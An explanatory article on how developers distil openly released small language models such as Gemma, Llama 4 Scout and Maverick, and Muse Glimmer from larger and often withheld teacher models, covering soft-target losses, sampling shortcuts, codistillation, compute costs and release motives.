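# Distilling openly released small models from a withheld flagship teacher

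## What it means to distil an open model from a withheld one

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually much smaller and cheaper to run. Several developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini) keep their strongest model on their own servers, train a smaller model on its outputs, and publish the smaller one for anyone to download. Meta did this with its Llama 4 models in 2025 and again with Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Google has very probably done it with its Gemma family, although it has not named the teacher. The Chinese company DeepSeek also trained small models on the output of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but it published the teacher too.

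What the public gets from such a release depends on how training transfers the withheld model's behaviour to the open one. Explaining this requires some terms.

### Tokens, probabilities and targets

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 3's vocabulary has about 262,000 entries and Muse Glimmer's has 202,048. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

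$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

The logits depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training has two broad phases. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text (14 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 3 model) and, at each position, nudges the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, first by training it on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then by having it attempt tasks and making the attempts that score well more likely (reinforcement learning).

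The hard target is the token that actually comes next in the training text. The soft target is the teacher's whole probability distribution at the same position. In the text "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the hard target at the last position is "Canberra". A teacher might give 93% to "Canberra", 4% to "Sydney", 1% to "located" and the rest to other tokens (the numbers are invented). Training on this distribution gives the student the right answer, along with the teacher's confidence in it, the most likely wrong answer, and evidence that the sentence could have continued differently.

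Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the method, which they called distillation, in 2015, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues on compressing large models into small ones. They argued that the small probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information that the right answer alone does not. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake it for a carrot, and the difference between those two tiny probabilities reflects what the classifier has learned about how things resemble one another. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) cites the 2015 paper for the way the Gemma team trained every model in that release.

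### Open weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model has open weights when its developer releases the trained weights for anyone to download and run. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard guest lecture *Open Language Models*, uses this definition and calls a model open-source only if its training data and code are released too. All the student models discussed here have open weights. A withheld model is one whose weights the developer does not publish, even if anyone can pay to use it.

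The difference matters most after something goes wrong. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can log requests, block a user, retrain the model or switch it off. Meta can't do this with copies of Muse Glimmer that other people have downloaded. The smaller of the model's two compressed text versions takes up 16.8 GB, less than many video games. It runs without any network access, according to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card for the compressed files. Deleting the download page would not affect existing copies, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets the people who hold them pass them on.

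Stricter licences do little to change this. Lambert notes that Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma let the company restrict use remotely (Gemma 4 moved to Apache 2.0), and that much of the content of such custom licences has never been tested in court. Those terms may give Google grounds to sue, but they cannot stop someone from running the model on an offline laptop. Anyone with the weights can also train them further, including to remove behaviour the developer put in. So if a dangerous ability of the teacher does end up in the student, the developer's only chance to catch it is before release.

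### Three channels from teacher to student

There are three ways to distil a teacher into a student, which differ in who wrote the text and what the teacher has to return.

In the oldest method for language models, the developer runs the teacher over ordinary pre-training text, records its probability distribution at each position and trains the student to match. Recording the full distributions would be impractical, because 262,000 numbers for each of 14 trillion tokens comes to nearly four quintillion. The Gemma 3 team therefore kept a sample of 256 tokens per position, and Meta kept the 256 highest logits per position for Muse Glimmer. Meta also saved computing time by collecting the distributions while the teacher was still in pre-training, which it calls codistillation. The ways of comparing the two distributions during training are covered in the sections on Gemma and Meta.

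A student trained on existing text always continues somebody else's prose. In use it continues its own, errors included, and one early slip can put it in a position that its training never covered. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write an answer while the teacher supplies, at every token, the probabilities it would have assigned given what the student has written so far. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on that model, describes the aim as teaching the student to recover when its text drifts. Meta found that reinforcement learning consistently gave better results after this stage than when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning.

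The remaining channel is text that the teacher wrote. The developer collects the teacher's answers, often with the reasoning trace (the written intermediate steps before the answer), and trains the student on them as it would on any other text. The student sees only hard targets, which the teacher chose. DeepSeek used this channel for its small R1 models. Meta used it alongside the other two channels for Muse Glimmer, keeping transcripts from its larger model, Muse Spark, that had earned a high enough reward. Meta also removed transcripts that revealed which model had written them, so that the student would not pick up the teacher's identity. This is a small sign that the developers expect written text to pass on more than skill.

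The access that these channels require is very unequal. Training on the teacher's probabilities, whether over existing text or over the student's own, normally means having the distribution at every position, for hundreds of candidate tokens, across a great deal of text. A commercial service normally returns the written answer and at most a handful of probabilities. Matching distributions token by token is also much simpler if both models use the same vocabulary. In practice, then, the people who can do it are the teacher's own developer, or anyone at all if the teacher's weights are public. (The word "normally" is there because a teacher could grade the student's answers in words or with a single mark. That works too, but it supplies far less information per answer.)

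Training on text that the teacher wrote requires only its answers, which a competitor with an account can collect. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are lobbying the US government for help against large-scale distillation. Outsiders can therefore still use a model as a teacher when its weights are private, but only the developer has access to the more detailed signal.

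### Why release only the student

Running cost is the reason developers give most readily. The Gemma 3 team designed its models for phones, laptops and high-end graphics cards. Meta built Muse Glimmer to fit into 32 GB of memory, and its developers list needing less computing power to run among the benefits of distillation. The teachers are much larger. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the Llama 4 models, puts their teacher, Llama 4 Behemoth, at nearly two trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, that is close to two terabytes, and few people own a machine that could hold it.

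But cost explains only why a developer makes a small model, not why it keeps the large one private, since publishing a file that few can run loses nobody money. On 15 October 2026, Meta itself released the weights of a model with 816 billion parameters, which needs a pair of top-end Mac Studio computers or a rented server to run (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

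The commercial reason is clearer from what companies do than from what they write about their teachers. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as selling controlled access to their best models while keeping the weights, but this is the journalist's description, not a quotation from the companies. Meta comes closest to stating the reason itself. It published Muse Spark Open under a licence with what it calls "limited commercial terms", which by Lambert's account include a separate agreement for firms that sell access to the model and exceed $20 million in revenue. Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its paid interface, according to the news site Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Both arrangements suggest that Meta considers revenue when deciding how to release its models.

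Google and Meta have both stated the safety concern, but only about models they did release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that openness spreads the benefits of AI and that developers must keep weighing it against malicious use. Meta wrote that it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights carry considerations of their own. Neither statement gives safety as the reason a particular teacher stayed private. In April 2025, Meta said it had not released Behemoth because the model was still training.

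### The cases

| Student | Teacher | Teacher's weights public? | Channel | How precisely the developer has disclosed the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | A larger model | Presumably not | Probabilities on existing text | No name |
| Gemma 3 | "A large IT teacher" in post-training (IT means instruction-tuned); no description for pre-training | Presumably not | Probabilities on existing text, then further distillation in post-training | Rough size and type, no name |
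| Gemma 4 | None mentioned | Unknown | Training "similar" to Gemma 3's | Not at all |
| Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Behemoth | No | Distillation of an unspecified kind | Name and size |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | No | Probabilities on existing text, mostly computed during Behemoth's own pre-training | Name and size |
| Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark | Not when Glimmer came out; a version of Muse Spark 1.2 since October 2026 | All three | Name, but no version |
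| DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, since January 2025 | Text the teacher wrote | Completely: anyone can download it |

The Gemma rows have the weakest support. The Gemma 2 entry rests on the Gemma 3 team's remark that it used a similar recipe, with distillation, for both models. A natural guess is that the Gemma 3 teacher belongs to Gemini, Google's private flagship family. The team describes Gemma as "codesigned" with Gemini, and Gemma 3 uses the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) of Gemini 2.0, which would help in matching probabilities token by token. Even if the guess is right, the specific Gemini model is unknown. The evidence for Gemma 4 is weaker still, because the team's accounts of pre-training and instruction tuning refer back to Gemma 3 but mention neither a teacher nor distillation. Gemma 4 belongs in the table only if the similarity to Gemma 3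 includes distillation.

Muse Glimmer's status as an open model distilled from a withheld one changed within months of its release. Muse Spark was Meta's first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. On 10 August 2026, Meta opened Glimmer and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta did so in October (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). The downloadable model is better treated as a close relative of Glimmer's teacher than as the teacher itself, because Glimmer's developers give their teacher no version number and the published Muse Spark has had extra safety training. It is good for rough comparisons of ability but worse for comparisons of behaviour.

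The table includes DeepSeek-R1, although its teacher is open rather than withheld, because outsiders can measure both the teacher and its students. Anyone with enough hardware can run the teacher, which has 671 billion parameters, and the students, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion, on the same questions under the same conditions, without relying on the developer's scores for the teacher. However, DeepSeek's students learned only from text that the teacher wrote. They can show how much a student learns from text, the one kind of teacher output that competitors can also use, but a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities might well perform differently.

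## Gemma: training on a larger model's token probabilities

Google DeepMind has published four generations of Gemma since early 2024, and it documented distillation best in the second. *Gemma 2* (2024), the report on that generation, gives the training formula and compares distillation with ordinary training. Gemma 2 came in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (2B, 9B and 27B). The team trained the 27B model on hard targets, as most developers do, and the 2B and 9B models on a larger model's token probabilities.

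Developers had been improving small models by training them on more text, but the gains grow only with the logarithm of the amount. The team estimated that recent small models needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve on the state of the art by less than 1–2%, so it looked for a way to get more out of each token.

### The soft-target loss

A loss is a number that measures how far a model is from its target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. At each position in the text, the small Gemma 2 models minimise

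$$\sum_x -P_T(x \mid x_c)\,\log P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is the text so far, $x$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, $P_T$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $P_S$ is the student's. The formula multiplies the natural logarithm of the student's probability for each token by the teacher's probability, adds up the results and flips the sign.

Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula but sets $P_T$ to 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all others, so the loss reduces to $-\log P_S$ of the actual token. In Gemma 2's version, the loss at each position compares the student's probabilities only with the teacher's, and the actual next token matters only as context for later positions.

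Suppose the text so far is "She poured the milk into the", the document continues with "bowl", and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The numbers are invented.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Share of soft-target loss | Push on logit, soft target | Push on logit, hard target "bowl" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bowl | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.485 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
| glass | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.241 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
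| pan | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.184 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| sink | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.046 | −0.08 | −0.10 |

The soft-target loss is the sum of the fourth column, 0.956. The hard-target loss is $-\log 0.50$, or 0.693. The higher soft-target loss doesn't mean the student does worse on the soft target, because the two losses have different minimums. The teacher is uncertain, so even a student that matched it exactly would have a soft-target loss of 0.852. This student's loss is 0.104 above that. The hard-target loss can fall to zero, but only if the student gives "bowl" a probability of 100%. That would be a mistake, since people also pour milk into glasses.

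The last two columns show how each target changes the student's logits. Because the probabilities come from a softmax, a training step pushes each logit in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The hard target raises "bowl" and lowers the other three in proportion to the probability the student gave them, so "pan" and "sink" go down by the same amount, although a pan is a much likelier place for milk. The soft target lowers "pan" only slightly and "sink" four times as much. It also raises "bowl" by less, because its probability for "bowl" is 0.70 instead of 1.00.

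In ordinary training, the hard-target pushes would average out to exactly the soft-target column if a great many documents contained this sentence and continued it as the teacher predicts, 70% with "bowl", 20% with "glass" and so on. But the individual pushes are noisy, because whenever a document has "glass", the hard target pushes "bowl" down by 0.50. Nearly every passage longer than a few words also occurs only once, even in trillions of tokens, so the teacher's distribution stands in for the missing repetitions.

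This is probably what the Gemma team means by distilling to "simulate training beyond the number of available tokens". The team also mentions "richer gradients". A gradient is the full set of adjustments that one training step applies to the model.

All of this assumes the teacher is right. If the teacher gives "sink" too much probability, the student learns to do the same, and Gemma 2's formula has no term for the real next word to correct the error.

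The formula also penalizes the student more for giving a token far too little probability than for giving it far too much. Suppose the student moved nearly all its probability for "pan" to "bowl", giving "pan" 0.001 and "bowl" 0.599. "Bowl" would then be closer to the teacher's value, but the loss would rise from 0.956 to 1.198, because the logarithm makes the loss large when the student almost rules out a token to which the teacher gives meaningful probability. Giving "sink" five times the teacher's probability raises the loss far less. A student trained this way therefore tends to spread its probability over all the continuations the teacher allows for, including ones it is too small to judge well.

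### Keeping 256 tokens per position

The formula needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes how the team reduced this requirement. At each position, they drew 256 tokens at random, with the chance of drawing a token depending on the teacher's probability for it. They set the teacher's probability for all other tokens to zero, then scaled up the remaining probabilities to add up to one and used them as the target.

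Keeping 256 values per token shrinks the data about a thousandfold, but 14 trillion tokens still produce some 3.6 quadrillion values, or about seven petabytes at two bytes each. A developer can avoid storing them by running the teacher alongside the student. *Thoughts on knowledge distillation*, a post on the forum of the AI company Nous Research, describes the drawback that the larger model has to stay loaded and running throughout the student's training. The Gemma team doesn't say whether it stored the values or ran the teacher during training.

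In the milk example, the equivalent would be to draw two of the four tokens. If the draw yields "bowl" and "glass", their probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 are rescaled to 0.778 and 0.222, "pan" and "sink" get zero, and the loss is 0.807. If it yields "bowl" and "pan", their targets are 0.897 and 0.103, and the other two tokens get zero. The student's target is therefore distorted at each position, and the distortions only partly cancel out. Assuming the two tokens must be different, the average target over all possible draws is about 0.78 for "bowl", 0.18 for "glass", 0.04 for "pan" and 0.003 for "sink". This distribution is more confident than the teacher's, and "sink" has lost most of its probability.

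The team doesn't say whether the same token can come up twice in a draw, or whether it also rescales the student's probabilities over the drawn tokens. If it does rescale them, the loss in the "bowl" and "glass" case is 0.584, and the step leaves "pan" and "sink" alone instead of pushing them down.

With 256 draws the distortion is much milder than with two. If repeats are allowed, a token to which the teacher gives 1% has a 92% chance of being drawn at least once, and a token at 0.1% has a 23% chance. Sampling gives every token some chance of being included, whereas Meta kept only the 256 highest logits for Muse Glimmer, which always excludes the token ranked 300th.

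The shortcut leaves out many of the tokens that are unlikely in a particular context, but rare knowledge can still be likely in context. The name of a village's only pub is obscure, but in a sentence that has already named the village and begun "the only pub is called the", a teacher that has learned the name gives it a high probability, and the sample will include it. Whether the student learns the name depends much more on whether such a sentence occurs in its training text, because in pre-training the teacher's knowledge reaches the student only at the positions in that text.

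### What distillation gained in Google's tests

In one of two ablations, the Gemma 2 team trained a 2B model on 500 billion tokens twice, changing only the training target. One run used hard targets, the actual next tokens in the text, and the other used the probabilities of a 7B teacher. The model trained from scratch averaged 60.3 over three benchmarks, which the team doesn't name alongside the result, and the distilled model averaged 67.7. Distillation gave this 7.4-point gain even though, by the team's account, 500 billion tokens is already ten times the amount that theory recommends for a model of this size.

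In the other ablation, the team kept the teacher at 7B, varied the student, and measured perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens.

| Student size | Perplexity, from scratch | Perplexity, distilled from a 7B teacher |
|---|---|---|
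| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400-million-parameter model predicts text as well as the 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch, which is two and a half times as large. This is more striking because perplexity measures how well a model predicts the real next token. The models trained from scratch were trained to do exactly that, yet distilled models of the same size did better after training only to match another model's token probabilities.

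The team concludes that the gain persists as students grow. The relative gain even seems to increase, from about 9% for the smallest student to 12% for the largest. But the scores are rounded to whole numbers, and a rounding error of half a point is enough to create or erase that trend. No student in this test was larger than 1B, so the released 2B and 9B students are outside the tested range.

These tests support the claim that distillation gives a better model for the same number of tokens, but their main weakness is that they don't hold computation equal. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model, and a 7B model takes about three and a half times as much to run as a 2B one. By this estimate, running the teacher over all 500 billion tokens more than doubles the total computation. The team doesn't test whether a 2B model trained from scratch with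 the same total computation, on perhaps a trillion tokens, would have closed some of the gap. The team's argument about logarithmic returns suggests that such a model would have closed only part of it. However, a developer that trains several students can spread the teacher's computation across them.

The team also compares the released 2B model with its predecessor from the first Gemma generation. The new model averages 50.0 on eight benchmarks, up from 44.0, after training on 2 trillion tokens instead of 3 trillion, and the team takes this as confirmation that distillation works. This evidence is weak because Google also changed the architecture between the two generations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from distillation. The new model also scored lower on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, with 20.1 against 22.0. The 500-billion-token ablation is far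 better evidence because only the training target changed.

### Who taught Gemma 2

Google scaled up the same arrangement for the released models. The team writes that it chose the 7B teacher in the ablation to keep a ratio similar to its "target distillation from 27B to 9B". Ji (2024), a Google consultant, states in *Gemma explained* that the company trained the 2B and 9B models with distillation "from the larger model (27B)". The team trained the 27B model from scratch and then published it along with the other two.

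Gemma 2's teacher for pre-training was therefore public, not private as presumed. Anyone can download both the teacher and its students, as with DeepSeek-R1, but here the students learned from full probabilities and not just from text. The downloadable teacher is the finished 27B model, though Google may have used another version of it for teaching. Pre-training distillation therefore passed nothing to the small Gemma 2 models that Google didn't also publish in the larger one.

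In post-training, the team fine-tuned Gemma 2 on answers written mostly by "the teacher, that is a larger model", and also had a teacher score the students' own text. The team describes a single procedure for the whole family. If it applied to the 27B model, the teacher had more than 27 billion parameters, and no open Gemma was that large. So a private model, which the team doesn't identify, very likely contributed to Gemma 2, though only in this later and much shorter stage.

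### Who taught Gemma 3

The Gemma 3 team distilled every model in the release, including the largest. The 1B, 4B and 12B models could have learned from the 27B model, as in Gemma 2, but the 27B model's teacher in pre-training must have come from outside the published Gemma 3 family. The team does not identify that teacher further.

Gemma 2 27B is a poor candidate for Gemma 3's teacher, because Gemma 3 switched to the tokenizer of Gemini 2.0 and the two models split text into different tokens. Ji (2025) warns developers in *Gemma explained* to use the new tokenizer to avoid errors. Sanseviero and Schmid (2025) write in *Introducing Gemma 3*, Google's guide for developers, that the distillation in post-training came "from a larger instruct model", which again suggests a teacher with more than 27 billion parameters. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, calls it an "unspecified larger teacher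 model" in its article *Vision-Language, Compact and Open*.

The clues point to a Google model that is probably larger than 27B, uses Gemini 2.0's vocabulary and has no public weights. A Gemini model fits best. Google had also used distillation in that family before, since the Gemma 2 team mentions it was used for Gemini 1.5. But a larger unreleased Gemma, or a model built only for teaching, would fit too. The Gemma 3 team evidently had more than one teacher, because it compared a small one with a large one in an experiment. The clues don't establish which it used for the release.

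The shared vocabulary on its own is weak evidence of distillation, because the team trained Gemma 2's 27B model from scratch and it also used Gemini's tokenizer.

Google's marketing has encouraged the stronger reading that Gemini taught Gemma, but its wording is too broad to establish that. The report on the first generation, *Gemma* (2024), describes the models as "built from the research and technology used to create Gemini models", and the launch announcement *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) uses nearly the same phrase. Research and technology can include the tokenizer, the architecture, the training software, the chips and the methods for choosing data. The Gemma 2 team, for example, chose its mix of training data using tests modelled on those for Gemini 1.0, a process that involves no teacher model.

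Google was already using the phrase for the first generation of Gemma, and the Gemma 2 report lists distillation among the parts of pre-training that differ from that generation. Google therefore applied the phrase to models that, as far as its reports show, had no teacher in pre-training, so the phrase is not evidence that later models had one.

One source directly connects Gemma to Gemini. Clement Farabet, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, gave a talk called *Google Gemma and Open Source AI Models* at an event run by WeAreDevelopers. The organiser's summary describes Gemma's capabilities as "often distilled from more advanced Gemini models". This is the most specific of the available statements, and Farabet was in a position to know, but the wording is the organiser's paraphrase. It also doesn't name a generation, "often" allows for exceptions, and "capabilities" could refer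 to post-training alone.

VentureBeat's *Google unveils open source Gemma 3 model with 128k context window* says that Gemma is not a distillation of Gemini 2.0 and does not learn from a larger model at all, but it gives no source for either claim. Google's developer guide contradicts the second claim, saying that Gemma learns from a larger model in post-training. This makes the first claim hard to trust, although it could still be true if the teacher came from another Gemini generation or from outside the Gemini family.

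Gemma 3's teacher was likely, perhaps very likely, a Gemini model, but this is unconfirmed. Measuring how much of a teacher's ability a student has absorbed requires the teacher's scores. Nobody outside Google knows which model's scores to use for Gemma 3, so any comparison with a particular Gemini model relies on a guess about which model was the teacher.

### Who taught Gemma 4

The Gemma 4 team calls its pre-training similar to Gemma 3's and names no teacher. The bibliography of the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* omits the 2015 distillation paper and the 2024 paper on on-policy distillation, both of which the Gemma 3 team cited for its methods. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, reuses a familiar phrase with the model name updated, "the same world-class research and technology as Gemini 3", and doesn't mention distillation either.

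Google may have stopped distilling Gemma, in which case "similar" covers the data, the filtering and the general recipe, or it may have continued and stopped writing about it. The word "similar" counts somewhat against the first reading, since Google used distillation to pre-train every Gemma 3 model and replacing it would be a large change to leave unmentioned. The second reading doesn't explain why a team that once published its loss function and ablations would stop disclosing such details. Companies do disclose less as competition increases, but that is a general observation and not evidence about Gemma.

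Two smaller clues are weak evidence for a teacher. First, Gemma 4 uses the tokenizer of Gemini 2.5, so a Gemini 2.5 model could have supplied probabilities directly. Second, the team still filters its post-training examples for "mistaken self-identification data", meaning text in which a model gives the wrong name for itself. The Gemma 2 report describes this filter as a step for cleaning synthetic data, much of which a larger model had written. Its continued use suggests that the Gemma 4 team is still training on text from other models. But the team might have kept the filter as a precaution, and text from other chatbots is common enough on the web to make it useful anyway.

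The largest change in Gemma 4 is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out a reasoning trace before it answers. The team doesn't explain how the models learned to do this. The models could have learned it from traces written by a Gemini model, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or from both.

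## Llama 4: distilling from Behemoth while Behemoth was still training

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and named Llama 4 Behemoth as their teacher. The size gap between teacher and students was much wider than in Gemma 2, where Google used a 27B model to teach a 9B one. Meta never released Behemoth. According to *llama 4*, a page of notes on a personal website, this was because the model performed poorly.

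All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In Maverick's expert layers, each token goes through one expert shared by all tokens and one of 128 others. The total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, and the number of active parameters, those that any one token uses, largely determines how much computation it needs. Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Scout has 109 billion, but both have 17 billion active. Behemoth has 288 billion active out of nearly two trillion.

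### What running Behemoth would cost

By a common rule of thumb, running a model over text, called a forward pass, takes about 2 arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Training takes about 6, because it adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The figures below are estimates from this rule, not numbers Meta has published. The last column uses the roughly 22 trillion tokens that Meta gives for Maverick's pre-training.

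| Job | Operations per token | Operations over 22 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Train a student with 17 billion active parameters | 6 × 17 billion = 102 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Run Behemoth over the same text | 2 × 288 billion = 576 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

If Meta had finished Behemoth first and then run it over all of Maverick's training text, the teacher's forward passes would have taken about 5.6 times as much computation (576 / 102) as training the student.

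The rule is crude, but it seems to be in the right range when checked against Meta's figures. Meta reports that Behemoth's pre-training ran at 390 trillion operations per second per graphics chip (GPU). At that speed, the rule gives 1.6 million GPU-hours for training Maverick, and Meta reports 2.38 million. Running Behemoth over the same text would take about 9 million GPU-hours, more than the 7.38 million that Meta reports for pre-training Scout and Maverick together.

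### Reusing the forward passes

Behemoth's own pre-training already included about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations of forward passes, a third of its total. Meta trained it on more than 30 trillion tokens, which by the same rule takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A commenter in the forum thread *Meta releases Llama-4 herd of models* arrived at the same total.

Every training step starts with a forward pass, which produces the model's probabilities at each position. A developer normally discards these after the step, but a student model can use them as soft targets. Meta trained Maverick on the probabilities from Behemoth's training run and called the method codistillation. The run supplied targets for "the majority" of Maverick's training data. Meta also added some new data that the run had not covered, and it ran Behemoth separately on that data to produce the targets.

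How much compute Meta saved depends on the share of new data, which it has not given. Each percentage point of new data adds about 5.6% to the compute needed to train the student. If 5% of Maverick's data was new, the separate passes would have taken a little over a quarter as much compute as training Maverick. At 18% they would have taken as much as the training, and at just under half, the most that "the majority" allows, 2.8 times as much.

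Meta hasn't said whether it stored Behemoth's probabilities or trained Behemoth and Maverick side by side. Storage would have been feasible if Meta kept only a small part of each distribution, as the Gemma 3 team did. Peng, Lv and colleagues (*Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, 2024) kept the teacher's outputs for at most 100 candidate tokens per position, which took about 15 terabytes for 100 billion tokens of text. At that rate, the outputs for Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 petabytes. Storage would also have let Meta start training Maverick later and skip Behemoth's earliest outputs, which it couldn't have done if the two models trained in step.

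### An older meaning of codistillation

Meta borrowed the word "codistillation" from work at Google. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) trained two or more models with the same architecture on the same dataset. Each model learned from the data and from the average predictions of the others while all of them were still training, so none was permanently the teacher.

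They wanted to speed up training. They found that a language model trained no faster with 256 GPUs than with 128, so they used the extra 128 to train a second copy. The two copies reached the single model's best error in half as many steps. The gain was much larger when the copies trained on different parts of the data than when they trained on the same part, so each copy was learning from the other about text it had not seen.

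Meta's version has a permanent teacher with about 17 times as many active parameters as the student, and Meta describes no benefit to Behemoth from the arrangement. Anil and colleagues ran an extra forward pass on every example, but a teacher the same size as the student adds at most about 50% to the computation. With a teacher as large as Behemoth, Meta had a much stronger reason to reuse passes it had already run. In both methods the teacher and the student train at the same time, which Anil and colleagues consider essential.

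### Mixing hard and soft targets

Unlike Google with Gemma 2, Meta combined the teacher's probabilities with the actual next token, in a loss that "dynamically weights the soft and hard targets through training". The general form of such a loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\sum_x \big[\alpha_t\,P_T(x \mid x_c) + (1-\alpha_t)\,y(x)\big]\log P_S(x \mid x_c)$$

Here $y(x)$ is the hard target (1 for the actual next token, 0 for the rest), and $\alpha_t$ is the teacher's weight at training step $t$, between 0 and 1. The other symbols are as in Gemma 2's formula, which is the special case where $\alpha_t$ is always 1. When $\alpha_t$ is 0, the formula reduces to ordinary pre-training.

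In the earlier milk example, a weight of 0.5 gives "bowl" a target of 0.85, halfway between the teacher's 0.70 and the hard target's 1. "Glass" gets 0.10, "pan" 0.04 and "sink" 0.01. The student still learns that "glass" is plausible, and the real text limits the damage if the teacher is wrong.

Meta has not published its weighting schedule, so nobody outside the company knows what weights it used, whether they rose or fell, or whether they depended only on the stage of training or also on the token.

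### What a half-trained teacher can teach

Codistillation gives the student targets from a teacher that is still training. A model starts pre-training with random weights, so its predicted probabilities contain no information about language at first and improve only gradually.

Peng and colleagues ran the closest public test of how distilling from a teacher that is still training affects the student. They trained a 9B model from scratch on 400 billion tokens and saved its probabilities along the way. They then used different parts of this saved data to train students with 1.9 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks.

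| Source of the soft targets | Teacher's weight | Student's average score | Change from hard targets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.7 | |
| First 100 billion tokens of the teacher's run | 1 | 29.8 | −20.9% |
| Last 100 billion tokens of the teacher's run | 1 | 36.3 | −3.9% |
| Last 100 billion tokens of the teacher's run | 0.1 | 37.9 | +0.5% |
| A finished 9B model | 1 | 38.3 | +1.6% |

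An unfinished teacher clearly harmed the student when it had nothing else to learn from. The evidence that an unfinished teacher can help is much weaker. Peng and colleagues took the 0.5% gain as a sign that it does, but that is 0.2 points, and at a weight of 0.1 the student learns mostly from the actual text. Even a finished teacher improved the score by only 0.1% at that weight.

The test was also much smaller than Meta's run. The first 100 billion tokens were a quarter of this teacher's run but would be about 0.3% of Behemoth's. For most of its pre-training, Behemoth was probably a much better model than any Peng and colleagues had after 400 billion tokens.

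A large model can also outperform a small one long before the large model finishes training. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained models of four sizes on between 10 and 300 billion tokens and used each to teach a 1.7B student, which trained on 50 billion tokens. Without a teacher, the student reached a perplexity of 12.2 (lower is better). An 8B model reached 12.8 after 10 billion tokens and 10.0 after 30 billion.

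This half-trained 8B model was also a better teacher than the finished one by some measures. The version trained on 30 billion tokens improved the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3%, compared with 2.8% for the version trained on 300 billion. Benchmark accuracy is noisy, but perplexity on unfamiliar kinds of text showed a similar pattern, with the gain peaking at 8.9% for the 100-billion-token teacher and falling to 7.2% at 300 billion. Lu and Liu attribute this to a mismatch between the models, with a large model's probabilities becoming less useful to a much smaller student after thorough training. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints* (2022) found something similar in image classifiers, where half-trained teachers were about 14 points less accurate than finished ones but produced equally good students.

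These results make it plausible that Behemoth was a useful teacher for most of its run, but they don't show that it was, because Lu and Liu kept each teacher fixed while the student learned, whereas Behemoth kept changing. A changing teacher might even help. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), a student mastered a small mathematical task by learning from two snapshots of its teacher as well as the final version, but only if both snapshots came from the short period when the teacher was learning the task. Maverick could have benefited in this way only if it received Behemoth's outputs roughly in the order Behemoth produced them.

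Codistillation may also reduce the problem of memorisation. Anil and colleagues point out that a teacher that has memorised its training data is of little use, because a teacher must supply information beyond the correct answer. A finished Behemoth might have memorised some of the text it was annotating. During pre-training, it made predictions for each passage just before learning from it, so it could have memorised the passage only if it had seen a copy earlier.

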